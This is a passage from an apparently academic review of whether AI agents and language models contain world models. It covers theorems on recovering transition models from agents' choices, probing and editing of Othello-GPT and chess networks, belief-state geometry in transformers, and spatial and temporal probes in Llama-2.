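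Few agents could cope with so many changes, and each choice has to suit a change that the agent may be unable to detect. More seriously, the theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as bets on the weather or labels for images. It therefore excludes most of the problems reinforcement learning is meant to solve, such as chess or pebble collecting, where each action changes the state and the new state affects the reward.

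### Achieving many goals

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents whose actions do change the environment. It assumes the following about the environment:

- It has finitely many states and at least two actions.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, and doesn't change over time.
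- The agent can see the whole state.

The agent's policy always gives the same action for the same goal and history. The simplest goals are to bring about one of a chosen set of states or actions now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of n subgoals in a fixed order, where n is the goal's depth. Goals can also allow alternatives, such as requiring a maintenance robot either to carry out a series of repairs or to find an engineer and report the fault.

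The agent needn't be perfect. It has a failure rate d if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times the best possible. If the best possible robot succeeds at a goal 60% of the time, a robot with d = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

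√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

for n greater than 1. This holds for every state, action and next state, so the policy as a whole determines a transition model. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works or how anyone trained it.

A transition model still contains less than the causal model in the 2024 theorem. If the state consists of the needle and the weather, a transition model gives the probability of each combination at the next step, but it needn't specify whether one affects the other within that step. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same environment.

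### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

The proof gives a method for extracting P. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with probability 0.3 at each push. We want to recover this number from the robot's choices alone. We offer it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Press the green button now, then push the door on N separate occasions, with the door opening at most k times.
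- Press the red button now, then push the door on N separate occasions, with the door opening more than k times.

The buttons only show which alternative the robot is attempting, and any two actions could take their place. We ask for the robot's first action with k = 0, then k = 1, and so on, until it presses green.

The robot can't affect how often the door opens in N pushes, so it can only choose the more likely alternative. With N = 50, the door has about a 45% chance of opening at most 14 times and about a 57% chance of opening at most 15 times. A perfect robot therefore presses red at k = 14 and green at k = 15. Dividing 15 by 50 gives 0.30. The published algorithm first subtracts a half from k, which gives 0.29.

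We can still learn a good deal from a robot that often fails. With d = 0.5, it may choose an alternative that is only half as likely as the other. At k = 13 it must press red, because "at most 13" has a 33% chance and "more than 13" has a 67% chance. At k = 16 it must press green, because the chances are now 68% and 32%. Its first green press must therefore come at k = 14, 15 or 16, which puts the estimate between 0.27 and 0.31.

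The method requires goals with no deadline. The robot can get from any state to any other, so it can always return to the door eventually, and so its best chance of success depends only on P.

This is also a more general answer to Brooks than the frozen lake example. The agent in the theorem sees the complete state at every step, but it can't tell from looking at a closed door how often the door will open in 50 pushes.

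For each transition, the proof uses only a small set of these either-or goals. But someone with an accurate transition model could in principle plan for any other goal in the same environment. Richens and colleagues suggest that abilities could emerge in training this way, since competence at a few simple tasks can require enough information to perform many others. The agent would still have to use that information when it was given a new goal.

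### How accurate the model has to be

If P = 0.5, n = 51 and d = 0, the bound is

√( 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50 ) = 0.1

so the recovered probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A depth of 51 corresponds to 25 pushes, because each push takes two subgoals, one to reach the door and push it and another for the result, and pressing the button takes one more.

For a rare event, the same depth guarantees very little. If P = 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. In the extraction method, a perfect agent chooses "at most k" even at k = 0, because a one-in-a-hundred event has a 78% chance of never happening in 25 trials. An agent that believes the event is impossible makes the same choices. The two agents differ on these goals only from 69 trials onwards, when the event is more likely than not to happen at least once. An agent could therefore be very good at fairly long tasks and still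 not know that a particular action occasionally destroys a machine. Even with d = 0, the bound doesn't fall to half the probability until the depth reaches 793.

Greater depth can compensate for a high failure rate. With d = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, and the bound for P = 0.5 and n = 51 rises from 0.1 to about 0.32. Increasing the depth to 501 brings it back to 0.1. For any fixed d below 1, the bound approaches zero as the depth grows.

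Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave their agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and trained ten agents for each amount. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Deeper goals hardly reduced the error for the least experienced agents, which was still 0.155 at a depth of 600, presumably because those agents knew the environment poorly.

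The theorem gave no guarantee about these agents, because each of them failed completely at some goals. Even so, the average error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. This is encouraging for the method, since no real agent is likely to be competent at every goal. But these were model-based agents, which learned a transition model from their experience and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model that is already there, but not that an agent built without one will form one.

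### Immediate goals

The theorem is uninformative for goals of depth 1, which an agent has to achieve at the very next step. Richens and colleagues explain why in a second theorem, where they prove that even if an agent is optimal for every such goal, its policy puts no limit on any individual transition probability.

An agent with only one-step goals needs to know which action is best, but not how good it is. If one lever opens a gate 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, it pulls the first. It would do the same if the figures were 20% and 10%. An agent with longer goals needs to know more, because it has to compare chances that depend on several steps. For example, it may have to decide whether two successes in a row with the better lever are more likely than a single success with the other, and it can't work that out from the ranking of the levers alone.

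### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If an agent chooses at random, its choices may not reveal all the information it has about its environment. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the green and red buttons succeeds at least half as often as the best agent at every value of k, but its choices reveal nothing about the door. The extended theorem therefore requires d to be below 0.5. It also gives a weaker guarantee, with a bound of about 0.18 for P = 0.5, d = 0 and 25 trials, compared with 0.1 for an agent that doesn't act at random.

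The result for hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it the required number of times, even if it never knows where it is. The only decision that matters is which button to press at the start, and the agent needs P to make that decision. Cifuentes points out that the agent can achieve such a goal without knowing it.

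An agent that can't tell when the door opens probably couldn't learn P, so this case is more relevant to the definition of a goal than to realistic agents. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long, which most real tasks have in some form, might make the result false, since wandering at random would no longer be a good strategy.

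Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most 15 openings in 50 pushes" sounds simple, but in the formal language of the theorem it is a list of more than three trillion alternative sequences. Two alternatives are enough if we ask the agent to choose between r openings in a row and m failures in a row. Suppose it prefers three failures in a row to one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures in a row. If it is optimal, then

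(1 − P)⁴ ≤ P ≤ (1 − P)³

which puts P between about 0.28 and 0.32. Richens and colleagues used similar goals in their experiment. Cifuentes proves that the error for an optimal agent falls roughly as log n / n, which is faster than 1/√n, so competence at simpler goals can be enough to determine an accurate model.

### Agents that are competent only in places

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any real agent could meet the theorem's standard of competence. They consider agents that act only on the present state and the goal. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, a non-optimal agent of this kind will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goals, because small errors multiply from step to step, as in Alaswad and colleagues' calculation.

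The agents in the 2025 theorem can use their history, so this doesn't refute the theorem. But it weakens the claim that the error approaches zero at greater depths, because that claim requires the failure rate to stay the same as the goals get longer. A real agent is more likely to be good at some things and bad at others.

Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time. They give the agent goals that depend only on that transition, and certify the transition if the agent's choices are consistent with its true probability. For certified transitions they prove a tighter bound when d is small. In one test they certified parts of a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, it often got stuck in loops.

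However, the certificate requires the true probability, or a good measurement of it, as a reference. An engineer with a simulator could use the method to audit an agent, but nobody could use it to learn about an environment they don't already understand.

Lu and colleagues also prove that for any set of goals on which an agent falls short, there is a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks good, so behaviour alone can point to the wrong model. Suppose a delivery robot always takes the long way round. The short corridor may usually be blocked and the robot knows this, or the corridor may be clear and the robot plans badly. Someone who sees only its routes and assumes it is competent will conclude that the corridor is usually blocked. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the agent is competent in the true environment, so someone has to measure its competence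 before extracting its model.

### Many goals and a single reward

The theorem applies to agents that can achieve many goals on request. An agent that maximises one reward has one policy for one goal, so nobody can offer it the choices that the extraction method needs. This is the most important gap in using the theorem to decide whether maximising a single number produces a world model.

The theorem can't simply be extended to cover such agents. In a corridor with a pebble at the right-hand end, for example, each attempt to move right might succeed with probability p and otherwise leave the agent where it is. The best policy is to keep trying to move right, whether p is 0.2 or 0.9, so an agent can maximise its return with no information about p except that it isn't zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge the general point that fully determining the transition probabilities requires the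 agent's policies for several goals.

The choices of an agent maximising a single reward can reveal more if the environment keeps offering different trade-offs. Suppose a pebble collector often has to choose between a guaranteed number of pebbles and a gamble that yields ten pebbles or none. If it maximises its expected total and chooses the gamble over three guaranteed pebbles but not over four, the gamble must succeed between 30% and 40% of the time. Varying the guaranteed amount serves the same purpose as varying k in the extraction method.

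One way to close the gap would therefore be to prove that, in some class of rich environments, any policy that comes close to the maximum return has to make enough choices like these for us to work out the transition probabilities from them. Silver and colleagues' argument that one reward in a complex world creates many subgoals makes this plausible, but they don't prove it, and the corridor shows that it depends on the environment. Even in a rich environment, we could probably work out only the probabilities that affect the reward, which for a squirrel wouldn't include how often a tossed coin lands heads.

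Another way is to put the goal in the agent's observations and give a reward of 1 whenever it achieves the goal. Training still maximises one number, the average success rate across goals, but the resulting policy can pursue many of them. Developers similarly train one language model with rewards on many tasks described in words.

Under this arrangement, the theorem's conditions hold only if the average success rate is extremely close to the maximum. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Testing each one with 50 either-or goals would take 100,000 goals. If all the goals are equally common in training, knowing nothing useful about one combination lowers an agent's average success rate by at most 0.0005. Training may never correct so small a loss. Still, a high average implies that the agent chooses well on most goals, so we should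 expect its model to be accurate in most places and possibly quite wrong in a few.

Both routes depend on successful training. The theorem shows what a competent agent's policy must contain, but not that maximising a reward will produce a competent agent. Richens and colleagues point out that their result implies that producing such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment.

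### Recovering a model and using one

A policy can also contain the information in a transition model without the agent using it. For example, the policy could be a table that lists the right button for each of the 100,000 test goals above. We could recover every transition probability from the table, but we would have to compare the entries and do the arithmetic ourselves.

As with Othello games, no table could cover a wide enough range of goals, because the number of goals grows exponentially with depth, even when each has only two alternatives. An agent that reliably handled new goals of this kind would have to work out its answers from something more compact, and a transition model is an obvious candidate. This is a reasonable inference, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

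Richens and colleagues say their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The method can also miss knowledge that an agent has, because an agent with a good model may plan badly and choose the wrong button. Distinguishing these possibilities requires evidence from inside the agent, such as the results of intervening on its internal activity.

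## Board games: what networks trained to predict moves represent

Researchers can most easily test what a network represents when they know the true state of its world. In a board game, the moves determine the board exactly, so researchers can check the network's representation of every square. Most of this work concerns Othello-GPT, a small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained in 2022.

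### The Othello-GPT experiment

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

Li and colleagues used two sets of games. One had about 140,000 games from championship play. The other had 20 million synthetic training games, in which a program chose legal moves at random. Each game was a list of tokens from a vocabulary of 60, one for each square except the four that start with discs on them. The tokens were arbitrary labels, so they did not indicate that B4 and C4 are neighbours, that there are two players or that discs change colour.

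Othello-GPT is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. It holds 512 numbers for each move so far. Each layer updates a move's numbers using those for that move and earlier moves. After the last layer, the network converts the 512 numbers for the latest move into a probability for each of the 60 squares.

On new games, the network trained on synthetic data gave its highest probability to an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. Li and colleagues also trained a network on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%. The network therefore can't have memorised whole games, though it could have learned local rules that work after any opening.

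Next, the researchers trained probes to identify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which scores each answer with a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, was wrong for at least 20% of squares, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer of calculation was wrong for only 1.7% of squares after the seventh layer, but its error rate stayed at about 26% on the untrained network.

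To find out whether the network used this information, they edited it:

1. Give the network part of a game and choose a disc to change, such as a white disc on E6.
2. After the fourth layer, adjust the activity for the latest move until the probe reports a black disc on E6.
3. Repeat the adjustment after every later layer, because the network partly restores the original board from activity that the edit didn't touch.
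4. Compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

If the edited board has 8 legal moves, the network's 8 most probable moves should be the same 8. Each illegal move among them displaces a legal one, which makes two errors. Scored against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, so at most 6 boards in 100 had any mistake after the edit. The method worked at least as well on boards that can't arise in legal play, where it reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network can't have seen those boards in training, so it must have used something more general than memories of complete positions.

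### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded from the failure of their linear probe that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, overturned this conclusion by training a linear probe with different labels, which marked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). On the same network, linear probe accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

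Some arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when

m × t = 1

Suppose the network's activity contains m and t as separate quantities. A linear probe can only calculate a score of the form am + bt + c. The disc is black if m and t are both 1 or both −1. The scores for these two cases add up to 2c, as do the scores for the two white cases, so the probe can't score both black cases higher than both white ones. A probe with an extra layer can in effect multiply m by t, which is presumably why it succeeded.

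This also fits the 75% figure. On average about 53% of the squares are empty, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed the colours of the rest would be right about 76% of the time.

Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players in turn, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both. A network that represents the pieces as "mine" and "yours" therefore needs only one version of the rule. Black and white seem more natural to a person who plays one colour for the whole game. A probe may fail only because the researcher described the world in the wrong terms, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a network has no model.

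The new description also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity, with an average of 0.10 errors afterwards. They could also erase a disc, with an average of 0.02. They found that the network separately represents which discs the latest move flipped.

A full set of linear probes uses 192 unrelated directions in the network's activity, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses probes that treat the square and its owner as separate concepts, to look for structure these directions share. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, also recover the board with probes of this kind. This supports the 2023 result and suggests that the network represents the board more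 systematically than as 192 separate facts.

### Could the probe be working out the board?

A nonlinear probe might work out the board itself from a record of the moves, and then we would learn little about the network from its success. *Agentic Large Language Models* raises this problem for the 2022 experiment and answers it with the linear result. A weighted sum can't trace lines of discs and work out which ones have flipped, so the network must have done most of that calculation. The untrained network's activity also carries information about the moves, yet the nonlinear probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong when reading it, which is further evidence that the probe doesn't work out the board by itself.

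Even a perfect probe shows only that a network contains information, not that the network uses it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained networks with between one and eight layers. A linear probe could recover most of the board from a single-layer network, about as well as from the first layer of the full-sized network, where it was right for 91% of squares. But editing the board represented in the single-layer network had no useful effect on its predicted moves, whereas a four-layer network did use its board.

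The single-layer network still chose legal moves about 95% of the time, apparently without the model of the board that the probe had found. A high rate of legal moves therefore doesn't by itself show that a network relies on such a model.

Hazineh and colleagues found that edits to the eight-layer network worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to either of the last two layers had no effect, although the probes were almost perfectly accurate there. The network had probably already used the board to choose its moves by then. These results are averages over only 50 games, but they show why researchers need to test where a network uses a representation as well as where they can read it.

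### Do the moves already contain the board?

The moves determine the board, so a long enough calculation can always recover it from them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore count a world model as "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it from the input. Part of the Othello board fails this test, because a simple count of tokens can show whether a square outside the centre is empty: its token won't have appeared. It is almost as easy to work out which player first put a disc there, because the players usually alternate. The disc's current owner is harder to work out, since a disc can change colour many times and each change depends on other discs.

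A probe's overall accuracy combines the easy and hard parts. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, separates them by comparing each probe with a floor, which is the score achievable from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, which is the score achievable from all of it:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor is 80% and the ceiling is 100%, a probe with 95% accuracy recovers three quarters of the gap.

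Garg re-examines four influential probing studies, including the one on Othello, by comparing their results with a baseline computed from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims hold, but the input text largely explains others. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't by itself answer the objection that the data already contain the information about the board.

The hard part of tracking an Othello board is working out which discs each move flips. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. The score rose from about 75 out of 100 in the earliest layer to 97 in a later one. If the flips had been easy to read from the moves, the probe should have done about as well in the earliest layer, so the improvement suggests that the network's layers compute many of them.

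Aviral Chawla, Galen Hall and Juniper Lovato vary the rules of the game in *MetaOthello* (2026), so that the same list of moves leads to different boards under different rules. The moves alone therefore don't determine the board, and a probe can recover it in every version only if the network's activity also reflects which rules are in force.

Othello-GPT also meets the second condition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, that the world model should be "emergent", meaning that it is not a simple function of the network's output. The output gives the legal moves, but many different board positions allow the same moves, so the board can't be worked out from the output alone. Reading which moves are legal from the network's activity would be much less impressive, because that is close to what the network is trained to output.

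Cao and colleagues do this, but they also distinguish between reasons why a move is illegal: the square is occupied, the move traps nothing, or the move is legal only for the other player. All such moves should get a probability near zero, so the ideal output wouldn't distinguish them, but linear probes can. This suggests that the network represents something about the opponent's options, which it doesn't need in order to list the current player's moves. Cao and colleagues haven't tested whether the network uses this information.

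### Do interventions prove what they seem to?

Richens and colleagues warn that testing a world model by intervention risks circularity. To decide whether an edit has worked, a researcher has to assume how the network would act if it used the model. If the network acts differently, it may lack the model or may use it in a way the researcher didn't assume. A successful edit can also be ambiguous, because an edit that changes the board position that a probe decodes might also push the network directly towards certain moves, without acting through an internal model of the board.

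This is less of a problem for Othello than for most domains, because the rules determine which moves are legal on the edited board. The simple edits that Nanda and colleagues used are also unlikely to work by pushing the network directly towards particular moves. To change a disc on E6 from "yours" to "mine", they add the same numbers in every board position. A direct push would favour the same moves each time, but the moves that become legal or illegal depend on the surrounding discs. An edit that produces the right moves on many different boards must therefore combine with information about the other discs.

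Researchers will find it harder to avoid circular reasoning when they study richer behaviour, because they may not know in advance what an edit to the network should change. If they edited a chess network's internal representation of the board, they would know which moves had become legal, but not necessarily which one a 1,500-rated player would choose. In ordinary conversation, they may not even agree on the right response to an altered belief.

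### Other networks and other games

Adam Karvonen extended the work to chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). He trained a network on written records of real games, only to predict the next character. Linear probes recovered the board from the network's internal state, and editing the network's representation of the board changed its moves. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports that further work on chess in 2025 had similar results with both probes and edits.

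Karvonen also found that the network estimated the players' skill, which helps with prediction because strong and weak players often make different moves in the same position. When he added a direction corresponding to high skill to the network's activity, its win rate rose by up to 2.6 times. The network could therefore play better than it usually did. It had been trained to predict moves, and in a game between weak players the most accurate prediction is often a bad move.

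Chess and Othello have the advantage that nothing is hidden. *Emergent World Beliefs* studies the same question in poker, where the visible record doesn't determine the other players' cards. A network that predicts poker well would have to represent how likely different hands are, so a probe would need to test for those probabilities rather than a single definite state.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the evidence to more kinds of network in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, training seven language models with up to 7 billion parameters on Othello. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary language gave no consistent advantage and often made the models worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, between 2.8% and 6.2% of attempts failed, far more than the roughly 0.2%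 expected if errors on the two moves were independent.

Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal activity. They looked for a transformation that would align one model's activity with another's, then measured how similar the two were after alignment. Similarity ranged from 69% to 97%. Yuan and Søgaard consider the results considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

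That seems wrong, because the scores compare the models with each other, not with the board. Two models could match closely because they had learned the same heuristics. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games. The pair with the highest score, BART and Mistral, matched at 97% on synthetic games, although each chose an illegal move about a third of the time. A close match therefore doesn't show that the models have learned the rules well. The legal-move results show that networks of more than one design can learn Othello, but the evidence for an internal board still comes mainly from the probes and edits.

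### Heuristics and a board together

Early critics of the 2022 experiment asked whether Othello-GPT had a world model or only a collection of tricks, and closer study found both. A group that analysed the network's internals in 2024 found many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, and judged that the network had probably learned a "bag of heuristics". The group couldn't rule out that the network had also learned one compact algorithm. Cao and colleagues describe an example from this work in which an artificial neuron responds to a move that traps a line of discs and updates the network's representation of the board to flip them.

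Such a rule is local, but it helps keep the board correct. A 64-cell spreadsheet could show an Othello position even if hundreds of small formulas filled it in, each handling one short line of squares. The two descriptions are compatible, because "board" refers to the information the formulas produce and "heuristics" to how they produce it.

Many local rules may be close to the best solution available to Othello-GPT, because its design forces it to do much of the work in parallel. A person would update the board after each move, using the board from the move before. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't repeat this step for a whole game, because it would need as many layers as there are moves. Othello-GPT has 8 layers, and a game can last up to 60 moves.

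The network also applies heuristics to the board after working out its state. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves. Its tool describes neurons with decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. For example, a neuron might respond when A1 is empty, B1 is "yours" and C1 is "mine", which makes A1 a legal move. Cao and colleagues report that the neurons for this trapping rule are concentrated in the fifth and sixth layers, which fits the earlier finding that edits work best in the middle of the network. These neurons can correctly be called heuristics, but they depend on the network's representation of the board.

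Other heuristics seem not to use the board at all. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer that gave the correct board with the first that gave the correct legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Late in the game most of the board is full, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. A rule such as "choose an empty square surrounded by the opponent's discs" may then work well without the complete board.

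The network still uses its board at that point. When Nanda and colleagues edited the board after the thirtieth move, the average number of errors was 0.11, compared with 1.99 without the edit. So the network probably runs several methods side by side, or makes a quick prediction in its early layers and corrects it later using the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "causally complete" if it fully determines the output, which Othello-GPT's board does not.

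The heuristics count against the stronger claim that the network has learned the rules as one general procedure. Such a procedure would work equally well on every board, while a collection of local rules can have gaps. Cao and colleagues find that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game to about 7% near the end. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate from 2022, which counts only the most probable move, but it shows that the network follows the rules less exactly than the earlier figure suggests. Coherence tests check for the inconsistencies that such gaps would cause.

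### What a network trained to win could ignore

Training a network to predict random legal moves is an unusually good way to make it track the whole board, because almost any disc can affect which moves are legal. A network trained to win needs only the information that affects its choice of move. If a move on H8 wins whether A1 is black or white, the network can ignore A1. In the extreme case, a table of perfect chess endgame moves gives the right move for every position it covers but contains none of the reasoning that produced those moves.

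The championship network suggests that training data affect which squares influence a prediction. Li and colleagues edited one square at a time and measured how much each edit changed the probability of the move the network rated most likely. For the synthetic network, the important squares were almost always those that made the move legal. For the championship network, many other squares mattered too, since experts choose moves for strategic reasons. Probes also recovered the board less accurately from the championship network, with an error of at least 9.4%. But it had trained on far fewer games, so we can't tell whether expert play or the lack of data caused the higher error.

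A network does not necessarily discard information it doesn't need. Training removes information only if that improves the objective, and a large network may have room to keep it. A network that first learned to predict a wide range of data and was then trained to win would probably retain much of what it had learned. A small network trained only to win is less likely to form a complete representation of the board. If a probe finds only part of the board in such a network, the missing part may never have mattered to the result of the game.

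## What language models represent of the situations they read about

Text usually leaves much more about a situation uncertain than a list of Othello moves does. Halfway through a detective story, several characters could still be the murderer, and a network that predicts the next word well has to allow for all of them. Ideally, it would keep a probability for each possibility and update it with every word.

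### Probabilities for what the text leaves hidden

Suppose a source is in one of two hidden states. It prints a 1 with probability 0.9 in the first state and 0.2 in the second, and the two states are equally likely at the start. When a 1 appears, we multiply each state's probability by the chance of a 1 in that state. This gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the first state and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the second. The total is 0.55, so the first state now has a probability of 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If the source stays in the same state, the chance that the next symbol is also a 1 rises from 0.55 to about 0.77.

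A source may also change state as it prints. The general rule is

new probability of s′ ∝ Σ (old probability of s) × P(print x and move to s′ | s)

where x is the symbol that appeared, the sum runs over all states s, and ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. Researchers call the resulting list of probabilities a belief state. It contains everything in the past that matters for predicting the future. An ideal predictor therefore needs to know how the source works, which it can learn in training, and then has to work out the source's current state afresh for each text.

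Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers they had trained to predict such sources. Their first source had three hidden states, so each belief state was a set of three probabilities that add up to 1, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The belief states of this source form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. A linear probe from the network's activity to the triangle reproduced the fractal, even on inputs absent from the probe's training. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe placed every point near the centre.

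For this source, however, one can work out the belief state from the probabilities of the next symbol, which the network has to output anyway. The second source avoids this problem. It prints two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. After the first bit, the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the ideal prediction is the same whatever the first bit was, even though the first bit will affect the third.

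In the network trained on this source, the distances between internal representations matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95. (R² is the share of the variation a fit explains, so 1 is perfect.) The R² for next-symbol probabilities was only 0.31. The network had therefore kept information useful for later predictions, although each prediction covered only one symbol.

Good prediction doesn't require this. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols, so it could work out what it needs when it makes each prediction. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-picked parameters that solves the three-bit task without representing the belief state linearly. Their result is therefore evidence about what gradient descent tends to find. It supports only the weakest of the four claims about world models, that the state can be read from the network, because they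 didn't test whether the network used it. They also studied only sources with three to five hidden states.

A network reading ordinary text couldn't store a probability for every combination of hidden facts. It could save space by treating the facts separately. If one fact has 3 possible values and another has 6, a joint list needs 17 numbers (the eighteenth follows because the probabilities sum to 1), whereas two separate lists need 2 + 5 = 7. The separate lists hold the same information as the joint list if the facts are independent given the text so far.

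Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, prove that this works for simulated agents that respond to each other's visible actions, provided that the agents' hidden states start out independent. Transformers trained on the agents' behaviour represented each agent separately. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the ideal new ones. The network therefore used the representation, which is the second claim. Editing worked less well for some of the other processes they tried, and all the data were synthetic.

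How a transformer updates its belief states is less clear, since it processes a text in parallel and can't simply apply the rule above once per symbol. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes a modified form of the rule that suits attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text.

### Belief states in ordinary language models

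The networks in these experiments had been trained only on the source in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead used six openly available language models without further training. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters, such as F, Q and V, from a hidden source. They had designed most of the 40 sources themselves, so the models had probably not encountered them in training and had to learn from the prompt how each source behaved.

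The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² of between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. For two of the four families of sources, the probes recovered them more accurately than is possible from the true next-letter probabilities alone. When the researchers replaced the belief state at the last ten letters, the predictions shifted to match the replacement. These results are evidence for the first two claims in models with ordinary training.

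However, the main model's predictions were usually only about as accurate as those of a rule that looks at the last three to five letters, so the probes found more information than the model used in its predictions. Balcells and colleagues also chose sources that the models could predict well, and they couldn't determine whether the parts of the belief state that don't affect the next letter influence later letters.

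Nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary prose, so the same test is much harder there. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to generated text. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction. A small network trained on this text tracked the ideal probabilities with an R² of 0.49.

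A control network scored 0.41 on the same text, even though the direction in its training text had jumped at random instead of moving round the ring. Most of the original network's score therefore reflects recognising the current direction from the words. Only the difference of about 0.08 between the two scores suggests knowledge of how the direction changes.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for belief states that had not been deliberately planted. In 5 of 13 candidate groups of features, the combined values predicted the next word better than any single feature did. One of these 5 also responded best to steering, and seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. But randomly chosen groups responded to steering about as well as most of the candidates, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

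### Maps and dates

Other researchers have looked for facts about the real world in language models. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the names of 39,585 places to Meta's Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' activity at the end of each name. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the R² was 0.91 on places not used to train the probes. It was 0.84 for the year a historical figure died and 0.75 for the date of a news headline, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

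A probe could score well even if the network contained no map. If the network only marks each name with its country, the probe can learn where the countries are and put every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. For the largest model, this error rose from 7% to 16% when the place's country was left out, compared with 50% for random guesses. The probe tended to put missing countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network represents location itself.

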